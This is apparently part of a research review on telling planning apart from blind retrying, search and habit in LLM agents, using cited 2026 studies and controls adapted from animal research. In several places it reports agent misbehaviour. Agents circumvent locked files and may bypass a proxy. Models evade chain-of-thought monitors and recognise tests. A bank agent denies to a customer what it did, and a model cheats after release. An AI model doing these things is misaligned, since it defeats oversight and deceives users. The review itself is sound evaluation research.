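To see what agents did after a denial, the researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex on two tasks, each 100 times under the control policy and 100 times under the strictest one. They then read all 200 runs under the strictest policy. The success rate barely changed on one task but fell from 90% to 29% on the other. The median cost roughly tripled on both, and the researchers attributed 97% of the change to the agent abandoning the blocked path and building another route, either by compiling its tools from source code or by finding substitute data.

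These workarounds were mostly permitted reroutes. The policy was meant to keep agents out of system folders and away from unlisted sites, and an agent can compile a tool in its own workspace without entering either. The locked-file tests, by contrast, recorded circumvention. An evaluator who counted every workaround as circumvention would mistake resourcefulness for disobedience.

A few of the attempts may have been efforts to evade the proxy by connecting to the internet directly. But an ordinary program that ignores the proxy settings makes the same request, so the denial isn't enough to tell which happened.

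The 97% figure also can't be extended to all 12 agents. Agents running in Codex added very few timeouts under the strictest policy. Most of the increase came from open-weight models in another harness, Terminus-2. The researchers did not read a comparable set of those runs, which may contain much more futile repetition.

In a task that required a statistics package, it is hard to tell how the agents found their route. The main site for such packages refused the agent's request in 31 of 36 trials. Agents then tried one mirror after another until they found an allowed repository that had the package. Every unlisted site gave the same bare refusal, so the agents had little feedback to guide their search. They may have predicted which repositories a company would allow, or tried the mirrors they knew in a habitual order.

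Agents can also find a permitted reroute when a tool is missing. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how government AI safety institutes tested two unnamed models on computer security puzzles. In some runs, the researchers removed the tool for running Python or the tools for running shell commands, but left both languages installed. The models ran Python from the shell or shell commands from Python. They also sometimes called a removed tool, probably because their instructions still mentioned it.

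### Four measures of repetition

Researchers have defined repetition in several ways, and the definitions can disagree about the same run.

- Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, count an action as looping if the agent made the same call earlier and got the same result. The two calls need not be next to each other.
- *TIDE* counts cycles, in which the agent's actions bring the environment back to an earlier state. An action that changes nothing is a cycle of one step. A cycle counts as a loop only if the agent has just completed the identical cycle. The loop ratio is the number of actions in these repeated cycles divided by all actions.
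- Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark*, asked models to get from one Wikipedia page to another by following links. A run contains a loop if the model visits any page more than once. The recovery rate is the share of runs with a loop in which the model still reaches its target.
- Seah and colleagues flag a run if the agent makes the same call, with the same inputs, at least three times in a row.

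In a hypothetical run, an agent looks for a package. Each time it connects to a server, it learns whether the package is available there.

1. The agent connects to the main server, where the package is blocked.
2. It connects to a mirror, where the package is also blocked.
3. It connects to the main server again, with the same result.
4. It connects to the mirror again, with the same result.
5. It connects to the main server a third time, with the same result.
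6. It connects to an archive, where the package is available.
7. It downloads the package.

Steps 3, 4 and 5 are looping actions under Chen and colleagues' definition, which is three of seven, or 43%. Steps 2 and 3 form a cycle under *TIDE*'s definition, from the main server to the mirror and back. Steps 4 and 5 repeat it, so the loop ratio is 2 ÷ 7, or 29%. The run contains a loop under Ziomek and colleagues' definition if we treat each server as a page, and it counts as a recovery because the agent got the package. Seah and colleagues' rule does not flag the run because no call occurs twice in a row.

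The table adds two more invented runs. In the "restart" run, a server is restarting, and the agent sends the same command four times. The command waits a minute and then tries the download, which works on the fourth attempt. In the "alphabet" run, the agent connects to six servers in alphabetical order, finds the package on the sixth and downloads it.

| Measure | Run above | Restart | Alphabet |
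|---|---|---|---|
| Same call and same result | 43% | 50% | 0% |
| *TIDE* loop ratio | 29% | 50% | 0% |
| Returned to an earlier state | Yes, then recovered | Yes, then recovered | No |
| Same call three times in a row | No | Yes | No |

The agent in the restart run has the worst scores, even though it may have predicted that the server would come back. The agent in the alphabet run ignored everything it might have learned from the refusals and still has perfect scores.

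*Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers a more lenient measure. Its agents explore a map and often have to backtrack to reach unexplored parts. When several destinations are worth heading for, the measure therefore penalises moves towards them only if they have added redundant loops or overused a path or place since the agent last made progress. This removes many false alarms, but it requires a map on which the evaluator can tell what counts as progress.

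### Why agents loop

An agent may repeat a call because it no longer has a record of making it. Chen and colleagues tested this by making two versions of each of 300 partial runs by Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. One version kept the record of the latest completed call, and the other left it out. The model repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it.

Long runs create this problem naturally, because harnesses often summarise the earlier history to save space. The same model looped in 29.0% of tasks with its full history and 57.3% with a summarised one. An evaluator who sees a loop should therefore check what was still in the context. An agent that repeats a call after the record of it is gone has forgotten the result, and the repeat doesn't show that the agent would have ignored the result if it could still see it.

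Missing records don't explain every repeated call, however. Under summarisation, about a quarter of the runs repeated a call whose exact text was still in the context.

Copying may explain some of these repeats. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) gave six very small models a fixed choice of four actions, one of which was sure to fail. The models gave the failing action a probability of 0.06 before any attempt and 0.54 after the context showed that action and its error message. Most of the increase came from having the action's text in the context, regardless of the outcome reported in the message. When the models were repairing programs, the error message pushed them slightly away from the failed code, but the tendency to copy was stronger.

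This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues' finding that a record prevents repetition, but the two studies used different kinds of actions. Gumaan chose the failing action, which the models would rarely have picked themselves, while Qwen3-8B had chosen the call that Chen and colleagues removed. Deleting a model's own choice recreates the situation that led to it. Gumaan likewise found that deleting the failed attempt before a retry made exact repeats 2.6 times as common. Gumaan's models are far smaller than those in current agents, so the copying effect may differ in strength in those agents.

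Larger models can notice a loop and still fail to leave it. Ziomek and colleagues read 18 runs each by Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Both models often planned several links ahead, and when they returned to a page, they nearly always noted having been there before. Even so, they often kept alternating between the same pages. In one run, Gemini 3 reached the page on the Parthenon and chose the link to Athens at both step 9 and step 15, for much the same reasons. At step 26 it recognised the loop, chose Ephesus instead and later solved the task.

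Recovery depended heavily on task difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro recovered from 62% of its loops on easy tasks and 10% on hard ones. Some of this drop may have little to do with the loops, since a model may fail a hard task even after it finds a new path.

### Repetition is a poor guide to planning

Agents that loop fail more often. In Chen and colleagues' tests with summarised histories, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of its runs with a loop and 12% of those without one. But a hard task can cause both loops and failure, so the difference doesn't show how much the loops contributed to the failures.

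Training an agent to stop looping does not necessarily make it much better at solving tasks. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer the action that had eventually got it out of a loop over the one it had repeated. The share of tasks with a loop fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but the success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. The success rate of a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rose more, from 37.7% to 44.8%. *TIDE* found a similar gap in an online shopping simulation, where DeepSeek-V3.2 had a loop ratio of 0.0% but succeeded in only 41% of tasks.

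In the joint testing exercise, Model E repeated itself more than Model F but tended to solve more tasks. Model E made the same call at least three times in a row in 28.9% of its runs, compared with 12.4% for Model F. In 55.3% of its runs, two consecutive passages of its reasoning were nearly identical, compared with 3.6% for Model F. Model F gave up in about 40% of its failed runs, so it often had fewer turns in which to repeat itself.

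When the researchers increased the randomness of Model E's output, the model tried about 140% more distinct commands on one set of puzzles, but its average score fell by 39%.

Some repetition comes from faults in the test. One agent wrote that the system was not responding to its tool calls and tried to give up, then did the same on the next turn. If its tools had stopped working, we can learn little from the loop about how the agent solves problems.

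Repeating a call can also be the right decision if the fault may be temporary. Let *t* be the agent's initial estimate of the chance that it is, and *r* the chance that a retry works if so. After *n* failed retries, the chance that the fault is temporary is

*t*(1 − *r*)ⁿ ÷ [*t*(1 − *r*)ⁿ + 1 − *t*]

If *t* and *r* are both one half, the probability that the error is temporary falls to 33% after one failed retry, 11% after three and about 0.1% after ten. A few quick retries are therefore reasonable, but not 86. A read-only error is rarely temporary, so *t* is low and even one retry may be wasted.

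Repeating a measurement can also be useful when a test is noisy, because the result may differ each time. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) found that three models still re-tested candidates too often, but that GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not.

*Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) labels a reasonable first attempt as exploration if it fails but provides useful information. It labels further attempts on a path already ruled out as noise, unless the agent meaningfully changes its approach. This rule is closer to what an evaluator wants to know than a count of identical calls, but someone still has to judge when the evidence has ruled a path out.

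An evaluator can avoid some of that judgement by changing only the error message. The download fails in every run, but the error is "service temporarily unavailable" in half of the runs and "blocked by company policy" in the other half. An agent that retries four times after the first message and not at all after the second is responding to the message. One that retries four times after either is probably ignoring it, if the evaluator has ruled out automatic retries. Responding to the message still wouldn't show planning, because an agent could have learned a separate routine for each error.

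## Testing a grid-world agent from outside and inside

An evaluator who changes an error message can see how the agent responds, but has to guess what happened inside the model. If the model's weights are public, researchers can examine its internal activity. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both the moves and the internal activity of one agent running on GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download. The agent crossed a grid of walls and open squares towards a goal, one step at a time, and saw the whole grid as text before each step.

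### Comparing the agent with the shortest path

The researchers generated 300 grids, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from fully open to maze-like, and ran the agent ten times on each. They used a standard search algorithm to find the shortest paths and counted how many of the agent's moves followed one.

The agent chose the optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. It always did so on grids without obstacles, but only 66.6% of the time in the densest mazes. The perfect score on open grids is not evidence of planning, since any step towards the goal is optimal there. Mazes are a better test because the shortest path can lead away from the goal, as in detour tasks for animals.

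Arghal and colleagues then reflected the grids, rotated them, exchanged rows with columns, and swapped the start with the goal, all of which kept the difficulty constant. None of these changes significantly affected the agent's average performance, and the researchers concluded that incidental features of the layout did not drive its behaviour.

But the averages may hide a bias. An agent that tends to try right first will do better on some random grids and worse on their mirror images, and the two effects can cancel out. A stricter test would measure how much the score changed on each grid, whether it rose or fell.

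The tasks with more than one possible goal were more revealing. In the first, a locked door blocked the way, and in every run the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal. This showed that the agent could carry out a two-stage plan, but it did not have to devise the plan because the instructions gave the order of the steps.

In the second task there was no door, so the key was useless. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. In the third task, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The agent picked up that key in 67.3% of runs.

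This resembles the inverted trap, because a familiar object still affects behaviour even though it no longer matters. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned from games to associate keys with progress. The instructions may also have contributed, since they included an emphatic statement that the agent must pick up the key before opening a door. Removing that statement from the tasks without a door would help separate the two possible causes.

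### Reading a map and a route

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every piece of text as a list of numbers (2,880 in GPT-OSS-20B). A probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact from these numbers. Researchers train it on many examples with the correct answers, then test it on new ones.

Arghal and colleagues recorded the model's activity just before it began its written reasoning and just after it finished. To look for a map of the grid in this activity, they gave a probe the recordings and the coordinates of a square, and the probe predicted whether the square held a wall, the agent, the goal or nothing. On 11 × 11 grids, a linear probe, which can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, was right 39.1% of the time, while a small neural network was right 75.7% of the time.

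The probe recovered a blurry map. It usually found the goal but also marked neighbouring squares as the goal, and it often missed walls. On average, its single best guess for the position of the agent or the goal was less than two steps off, even on the largest grids.

Other probes predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once. A probe that predicted them one by one, using its own earlier predictions, might have constructed a plausible route by itself.

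| What the probe predicted | Correct before reasoning | Correct after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of a square | 75% | 60% |
| Next move | 41.5% | 66.5% |
| Next five moves, all correct | 7.3% | Less than 7.3% |

After the model reasoned, the map of the grid was harder to decode from its activity, while its next move was easier to decode. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity from representing the grid to choosing a step. But their probes read the activity at only a few positions in the text, so the map may still have been available at other positions.

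Getting five moves in a row right 7.3% of the time may not be evidence of a stored route. Random guessing would do so only about 0.1% of the time, but routes often contain straight stretches, and a fair comparison would have to allow for them. If we assume the agent kept its direction 65% of the time, a probe that read only the next move and repeated it would get all five right in 0.415 × 0.65⁴ = 7.4% of runs.

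The decoded map may explain some of the agent's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map, so the agent may have been heading sensibly for a goal it had misplaced. But of the moves that were suboptimal on the decoded map, between 61% and 87%, depending on grid size, were optimal on the real grid, so the agent must often have used details that the probe missed.

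### Decodable information may have no effect

A probe can succeed even if the model never uses the information the probe reads. The grid is part of the model's input, so traces of it may remain in the model's activity without affecting the next move. The probe may also compute part of the answer itself, for example by combining the agent's and goal's positions into a direction.

To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change it and see whether the behaviour changes too. They could alter the activity so that the decoded goal moves from the agent's left to its right, with everything else unchanged. If the agent then turns right, and an equally large but unrelated change has no effect, the model was using the goal's position.

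Arghal and colleagues also tried a cruder intervention called activation patching. They made pairs of grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal, chosen so that each had a different best move. They then copied the model's activity from one grid into its run on the other. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 runs. Copying all the layers did change it, but only when the copied activity was at the grid's text or immediately before the answer. Replacing all the activity at the grid's text is much like showing the model a different grid, so this doesn't show that the decoded map guides its moves, and the researchers leave that question open.

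*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports clearer results for a simpler decision, which was whether two small reasoning models would call a tool or answer without one. A probe could predict the decision before the models had written any reasoning. Given one case that ended in a tool call and one that did not, it ranked the two correctly more than 90% of the time.

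The researchers then subtracted the average activity in cases without a tool call from the average in cases with one. Adding this difference to the model's activity made a tool call more likely, and subtracting it made one less likely. At the strongest settings, these changes reversed 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, test and direction. Similar changes derived from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. The models' decisions therefore depended on something closely tied to the information the probe had detected.

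A probe's success doesn't guarantee that steering will change a model's behavior. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), probes could partly predict a reasoning model's final answer, but attempts to change that answer by steering had little success.

### Unable to plan or not trying

An agent may also take a poor route because it puts little effort into finding a better one. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as an agent's tendency to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. This is different from the definition in animal learning theory, which concerns what an action depends on. Their measure is

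GD = (*R* − *R*₀) ÷ (*R*\* − *R*₀)

where *R* is the agent's average score, *R*₀ is the score from random actions, and *R*\* is the best average score the agent's abilities would allow. A value of 1 means that the agent uses its abilities fully, and 0 means that it does no better than chance.

Researchers can't observe *R*\* directly, so Everitt and colleagues estimated it from subtasks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower, using a measuring tool that gave slightly wrong readings. They first asked the model only to estimate the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations in which they added recorded errors to the blocks' real heights and chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of these towers was their estimate of *R*\*.

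The same approach could work in a grid. Two agents might each reach the goal within the allowed number of moves in 40% of runs, while random moves succeed in 5%. The evaluator would separately test each agent's ability to read the positions on the grid, find a route when told the positions, and follow a given route. If an agent needs all three abilities and its errors are independent, multiplying its three success rates gives an estimate of *R*\*.

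| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the positions correctly | 95% | 95% |
| Finds a route | 50% | 95% |
| Follows a given route | 95% | 95% |
| Estimated best success rate, *R*\* | 45% | 86% |
| Actual success rate, *R* | 40% | 40% |
| GD | 0.35 ÷ 0.40 = 0.88 | 0.35 ÷ 0.81 = 0.43 |

Agent C does nearly as well as its abilities allow, and its main weakness is finding routes. Agent D can find routes when asked but often fails to do so in the full task.

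Everitt and colleagues found a similar shortfall in real models. All eight models they tested measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and continued without doing so. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they still fell short of what its measuring ability would have allowed.

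An agent can score low for reasons other than a lack of effort. Agent D might have trouble combining the three steps, although Everitt and colleagues found from the logs that their models nearly always understood how the steps fitted together. The agent may also be pursuing another aim, such as finishing quickly because training rewarded short answers. If the only route breaks a restriction, the agent may score low because it is respecting that restriction. A high score doesn't show planning, since an agent can put its full ability into feedback-guided search.

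### When written reasoning is evidence of a plan

An agent's written prediction that a workaround will succeed is good evidence of planning only if the text helped to produce the action.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) makes the best case for relying on such text. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave three models mathematics problems too hard for them, along with clues to the answers, so a correct answer meant the model had used the clue. Some clues were so complex that the models could use them only by reasoning in writing. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue.

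Another model read the reasoning without seeing the clue and judged whether there had been one. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that did not. When a clue was simple enough to use without written reasoning, the models often left it out of their explanations, but the judging model still caught about 99% of these cases.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, also found that difficulty matters. They compared how early a probe could identify a model's final answer with how early a reader could find it in the written reasoning. On fairly easy questions, the probe could often identify the answer long before the reader could. On hard science questions, the probe and the reader improved at closer to the same rate. Their measure of the mismatch was 0.417 for DeepSeek-R1 on the easy questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. For GPT-OSS-120B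 it fell only from 0.435 to 0.227, so a mismatch can remain even on hard questions.

The reasoning doesn't need to be complete to be useful. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can skip the fact that 2 × 2 = 4 while doing a long multiplication, and a reader can still follow it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that in almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did much better than those that read only actions and answers.

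The first evidence against comes from the steered models. One user asked a model to play the song "Baby Shark", but its only tool changed the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. When Esakkiraja and colleagues steered it towards a tool call, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. In one set of tests, two judge models agreed on how to classify the reasoning behind 58 reversed decisions. In 53 of these, they found that the model had invented facts, settings or user intentions to justify the tool call. A reader can't tell from such reasoning that the decision came from elsewhere.

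Explanations a model gives after acting may be even less reliable. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted sentences into models' reasoning, such as a reason to avoid mentioning Einstein. The inserted text influenced the answers, but the models did not disclose this. An evaluator should therefore rely more on what an agent wrote before acting than on its later explanation.

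Much of this evidence can be explained if written reasoning is most informative when the model needs it. Changing a file's permissions is familiar enough that a coding agent can probably do it without working anything out, so a sentence announcing it adds little evidence. Fable 5.1's prediction that a new helper would treat its instruction as coming from the user is better evidence, because the route was unusual.

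Evaluators can test whether an agent's written predictions affect its actions by editing them. For example, an agent might write that a filter checks file names, when it could equally well check file sizes. The evaluator changes "names" to "sizes" and lets the run continue. If the agent uses its written prediction, it should now make the file smaller instead of renaming it.

Some runs need a neutral edit as a control. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that disrupting the format of a model's reasoning was enough to change its behaviour, so cutting the reasoning short exaggerated how much the model depended on it. Comparing partial reasoning with neutral filler showed that the content had a modest but reliable effect.

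The favourable results may also be going out of date. METR's models date from 2025. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models are likely to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable, partly because better base models can do more without writing it down and further training can give models more control over what they write.

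GPT-6 Astra shows a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can read its reasoning, according to the model card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI also found that Astra-class models could evade these monitors, mostly in tests that instructed them to. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Evaluators therefore need to repeat tests like METR's on each new model before they treat its reasoning as evidence of a plan.

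### Animals and closed models

Animal researchers have no written reasoning to read. They can record from some of a rat's brain cells or silence a region, but they can't record every cell, or copy the rat's brain activity in one maze and reproduce it while the rat runs another. *Portia* spiders may remember a route after losing sight of their prey, but nobody has read that route from a spider's brain or altered it to see whether the spider changes course.

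Without the developer's help, evaluators of closed models can't inspect or alter internal activity, so they can't use probes, steering or activation patching, or run the silencing test that Schulz and Scheuber propose for trained habits. They also may not see the full reasoning, and a summary can omit the agent's prediction of what would happen. They can still calculate Everitt and colleagues' measure, which needs only scores.

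## Combining the controls in one agent evaluation

The controls from animal and infant research also need only an agent's behaviour, so evaluators can use them on closed models. Tarsitano and Jackson needed a new spider for each trial, because a spider that has walked one detour is no longer new to the task. But an evaluator can start the same language model from the same state as often as the budget allows, or copy a run halfway through and change one message in one of the copies.

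### Copies that are never naive

Repeated runs are independent only if nothing carries over between them. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), researchers cleared nearly all of the agent's saved state before each independent run, kept simultaneous runs in separate folders, and replaced the task's real identifier with a random one. They warn that a capable agent may still recognise a public task from what it sees.

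Copying a run works best when the evaluator changes only what reaches the agent from outside, such as an error message. If the evaluator rewrites the agent's own earlier text, the agent may notice. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text into models' earlier turns that contradicted their usual preferences, for example by favouring big-budget games over independent ones. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on the method, and never disowned text it had written. Models also often went back to their usual answer without reporting anything wrong. In some coding transcripts, the clue was a hidden formatting tag that the evaluation software had added when it reloaded old messages. An evaluator who edits an agent's written predictions, or replaces its earlier commands with a summary, therefore needs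 a neutral edit for comparison.

The disadvantage of testing a language model is that every copy has already been trained on many tasks like the one in the test, and often on the published test itself. Answers can also leak through the test environment. For example, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, discovered that agents had found a solution to one of its security puzzles in a configuration file.

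### Behaviour that the training text predicts

A model's training text probably also describes the experiments behind the controls. The model may therefore reproduce their results, such as the finding that rats stop pressing a lever for food they have come to dislike. Schulz and Scheuber call this the extrapolation explanation, in which a model responds as its training text suggests a subject would, without the process researchers are looking for. They reviewed 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them. None of the studies of machines trained on text had tested for extrapolation.

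In one of their two checks, at least two models from other developers read what the subject will read and forecast the result, once for a person and once for a model. The researchers decide beforehand how close a forecast must be to count as a match. If the forecasts get the direction and size of the effect right, the experiment can't distinguish the process from extrapolation. In one of the 43 studies, GPT-4 gave more anxious answers to a questionnaire after reading about traumatic events, and less anxious ones after a relaxation text. Three models from other developers predicted both changes.

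This check works poorly for planning. A forecasting model that reads the manual for an invented tool can work out the route itself, so it will often correctly predict what a planner does. Schulz and Scheuber accept that a match doesn't show that the subject lacks the process, but under their rule researchers would still have to disregard the matching behavior. Here, that would be the agent's correct first choices, which are the best evidence of planning.

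Forecasts would be more useful if the evaluator ran the forecasting models twice, once with the manual and once without. If the models predict the workaround from the denial alone, the route is familiar, and the agent could have taken it out of habit. If they predict it only with the manual, the agent probably needed the manual too.

The other check uses a told copy to test for changes that training has made to a model's weights. A told copy is the model from before that training, with the training examples placed in its context. Suppose a developer suspects that training on blocked downloads has taught an agent to use mirrors. If the told copy also uses mirrors, reading the examples was enough to produce the behaviour. If it doesn't, training probably added something that reading the examples did not, as long as the copy can use such examples in a separate task.

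Outside evaluators rarely have the earlier version of a model, and even a developer may not know which examples taught the behaviour. Evaluators also can't use a told copy to distinguish a routine from planning, because an agent that learned in training that mirrors often work could use that knowledge to predict that one will work now.

### Agents that recognise a test

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 transcripts and asked which came from evaluations and which from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each family of closed models, the newest did best. These scores are probably an upper limit on how well models detect evaluations unprompted, since a model may not think of the possibility until asked. They also depend on the models answering honestly, which nobody has tested.

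Counting the runs in which a model mentions a test gives a lower limit on how often it recognizes one. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes of all six models' internal activity could distinguish test prompts from real ones, so a model can carry this information without writing about it.

Evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests made it misbehave more often in some scenarios. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites another experiment, in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had little effect on open-weight models' answers.

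The controls compare versions of the same task, so an agent's recognition that it is being tested distorts the results less if it is equally common in all versions. An agent that suspects a test may attempt fewer workarounds throughout, but the difference between versions can still be detectable unless the rates fall close to zero. The comparison is less reliable if one version looks more artificial than the other. A locked file that nobody needs may look like bait, and a limit of nine "knots" per "bale" looks odder than a limit of 10 megabytes per file. The evaluator should measure how realistic each version seems and adjust the versions until they seem equally realistic.

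Developers can make tests more realistic by building them from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) cut real ChatGPT conversations off after a user message and had a new model write the next response. The new model showed signs of recognising a test about as often as models do in ordinary use. Simulating tools was harder. The researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would cheat in one particular way 1.7 times in every 100,000 responses, but the rate after release was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

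Outside evaluators can run the agent in the harness its users have. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, showed models pairs of transcripts, one simulated and one real, and asked which was more realistic. The models would choose the simulated transcript 50% of the time if they could not tell the two apart. Using a real coding harness raised how often they chose it from 9% to 21% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 3% for Claude Opus 4.8. Having a model criticise and rewrite each simulated action also helped, but the tests then drifted from their intended scenarios. This is a particular problem for a control condition, which should change only one feature.

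Lim and Neo's continuations did much better, scoring about as high as real sessions on a similar measure with a different judge. The most practical remedy may therefore be to introduce the invented tool partway through a real session, presented as a company's in-house program with its own manual.

### Effects of the harness

The harness can change whether an agent persists after a denial. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) gave models a note saying that a failed call could not be fixed and that they should tell the user. Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 95% of cases without the note, and in every case when the note came in a new message after the failed call. When the harness deleted the failed call and added the same note to the user's earlier message, the model stopped in only 2% of cases. An evaluator who saw only the 2% result could easily conclude that the model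 retries blindly.

The wording of a denial also affects what an agent does next. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) measured how often two agents declined to answer a question after a search tool refused to help. They declined 79.5% of the time after a bare refusal, 83.7% after an explanation and 92.5% after a direct instruction. A denial can also suggest the next step. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) found 3,001 error messages in 150 popular collections of tools for agents, and 949 of them included instructions on what to do next. If a denial names a working route and the agent tries that route first, its choice shows only that it read the message.

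The size of these effects varies between models. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested four models as assistants in a simulated bank, each in five harnesses. One model handled 93.6% of cases correctly when a second copy of it reviewed its actions, but 82.1% when it had to search for the bank's rules. Another model's score varied by only 1.9 percentage points across the five harnesses. In 26% of violations, the agent denied to the customer what it had just done, so evaluators need to read the record of actions as well as the conversation.

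Some evidence suggests that the harness hardly affects whether an agent succeeds. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), differences between harnesses explained 0.3% of the variation in success on coding tasks, compared with 2.7% for models. But Kimi K3 used twice as much text per solved task in one harness as in another, so persistence may depend on the harness even when success does not. Harnesses also set different limits on how long an agent can continue, such as 30 and 50 iterations in *PAST-Bench* (2026).

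Simulated users can also affect persistence. In a run from *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), Grok 4.6 had to look up an order. This did not require a PIN, but the agent asked for one anyway, and the simulated customer made one up. The agent submitted that PIN 18 times and was refused each time, although it had already found the order's status. It seems to have been retrying blindly, but it might never have started without the invented PIN.

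Evaluators can address this by testing the model in the harness people will actually use and keeping that harness the same in every version of the task. To draw conclusions about the model itself, they should also run the whole set in a second harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) recommends comparing any difference between harnesses with the difference between two runs in the same harness, because some of the variation is random.

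### What each explanation predicts

The table assumes that an agent works in only one of the four ways. "Baseline" is how often the agent would choose a working route without figuring out where it leads.

| Control | Blind retrying | Feedback-guided search | Learned routine | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | At the baseline | At the baseline | At the baseline, unless a working route looks familiar | Above the baseline |
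| Feedback removed | No change | Success falls to chance | No change | Little change, perhaps more checking |
| Goal absent | Fewer attempts if it was pursuing the goal | Fewer attempts | As many attempts, if the denial triggers them | Fewer attempts |
| Inert restriction | Takes the direct route | Takes the direct route | Uses the workaround anyway | Takes the direct route |
| Changed cues | No change | Little change | Success falls if the routine needs the old cues | Little change |
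| Goal cancelled or shortcut opened | May stop; finds the shortcut only by luck | Stops; may keep to the old route while it still works | Continues by the old route | Stops, or takes the shortcut |

Some of these controls are easier to use with agents than others. The last one needs two entries because an evaluator can cancel a goal during a session but usually can't vary how much training the agent had beforehand.

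| Control | Result in animals or infants | Does it transfer to agents? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | Spiders chose the correct walkway in 251 of 266 single trials | With changes | No model is naive, so the test needs invented routes and a measured baseline |
| Feedback removed | Crows stepped on the string after 56% of pulls, down from 96%, when a board hid the meat | Directly | The harness supplies every result, so the evaluator can withhold any of them |
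| Goal absent | Nine-month-olds left a cloth alone when the toy was not on it | Directly | The evaluator only has to change what the restricted resource contains |
| Inert restriction | A chimpanzee avoided a harmless trap in 39 of 40 trials | With changes | The workaround must cost something, or caution will look like habit |
| Changed cues | One of seven rooks solved both tubes that ruled out its earlier rule | With changes | The new wording may be harder in itself, so the agent needs practice and comparison tasks |
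| Goal cancelled or shortcut opened during a session | Rats pressed less for food they had come to dislike | With changes | The evaluator must check that the agent understood the message |
| The same control after brief and long training | Rats with long training kept pressing | Not yet usable | Outside evaluators can't vary the training |

### First choices and the right baseline

Suppose the evaluator expands the archive task from four transfer commands to 12. The direct command, "publish", doesn't work. Two of the other commands lead to the archive, and the manual explains where each command sends a file. An agent that chooses at random has a 1 in 6 chance of success on its first try. It needs an average of six tries to succeed if it can repeat commands, and about 4.3 if it never does ((12 + 1) ÷ (2 + 1)).

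In ten independent tasks, each with new commands and a new manual, the agent's first choice works six times. The probability that random choice would do at least this well is

C(10, 6)(1/6)⁶(5/6)⁴ + C(10, 7)(1/6)⁷(5/6)³ + … + (1/6)¹⁰ ≈ 0.0024

This may be weaker evidence that the agent used the manual than it looks, because a trained model doesn't choose at random. It may be more likely to choose a command called "deposit" than one called "scatter", or the first entry in the manual than the seventh. If such tendencies lead it to a working command 45% of the time, the probability of six or more successes rises from 0.24% to 26%.

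The evaluator can measure these preferences with a goal-absent version. The commands, the manual and the failure of "publish" stay the same, but the user only wants the report moved out of its current folder, to any other location. The agent still has to choose a command, but it no longer needs one that leads to the archive. The baseline is the share of runs in which it chooses one of the same two commands.

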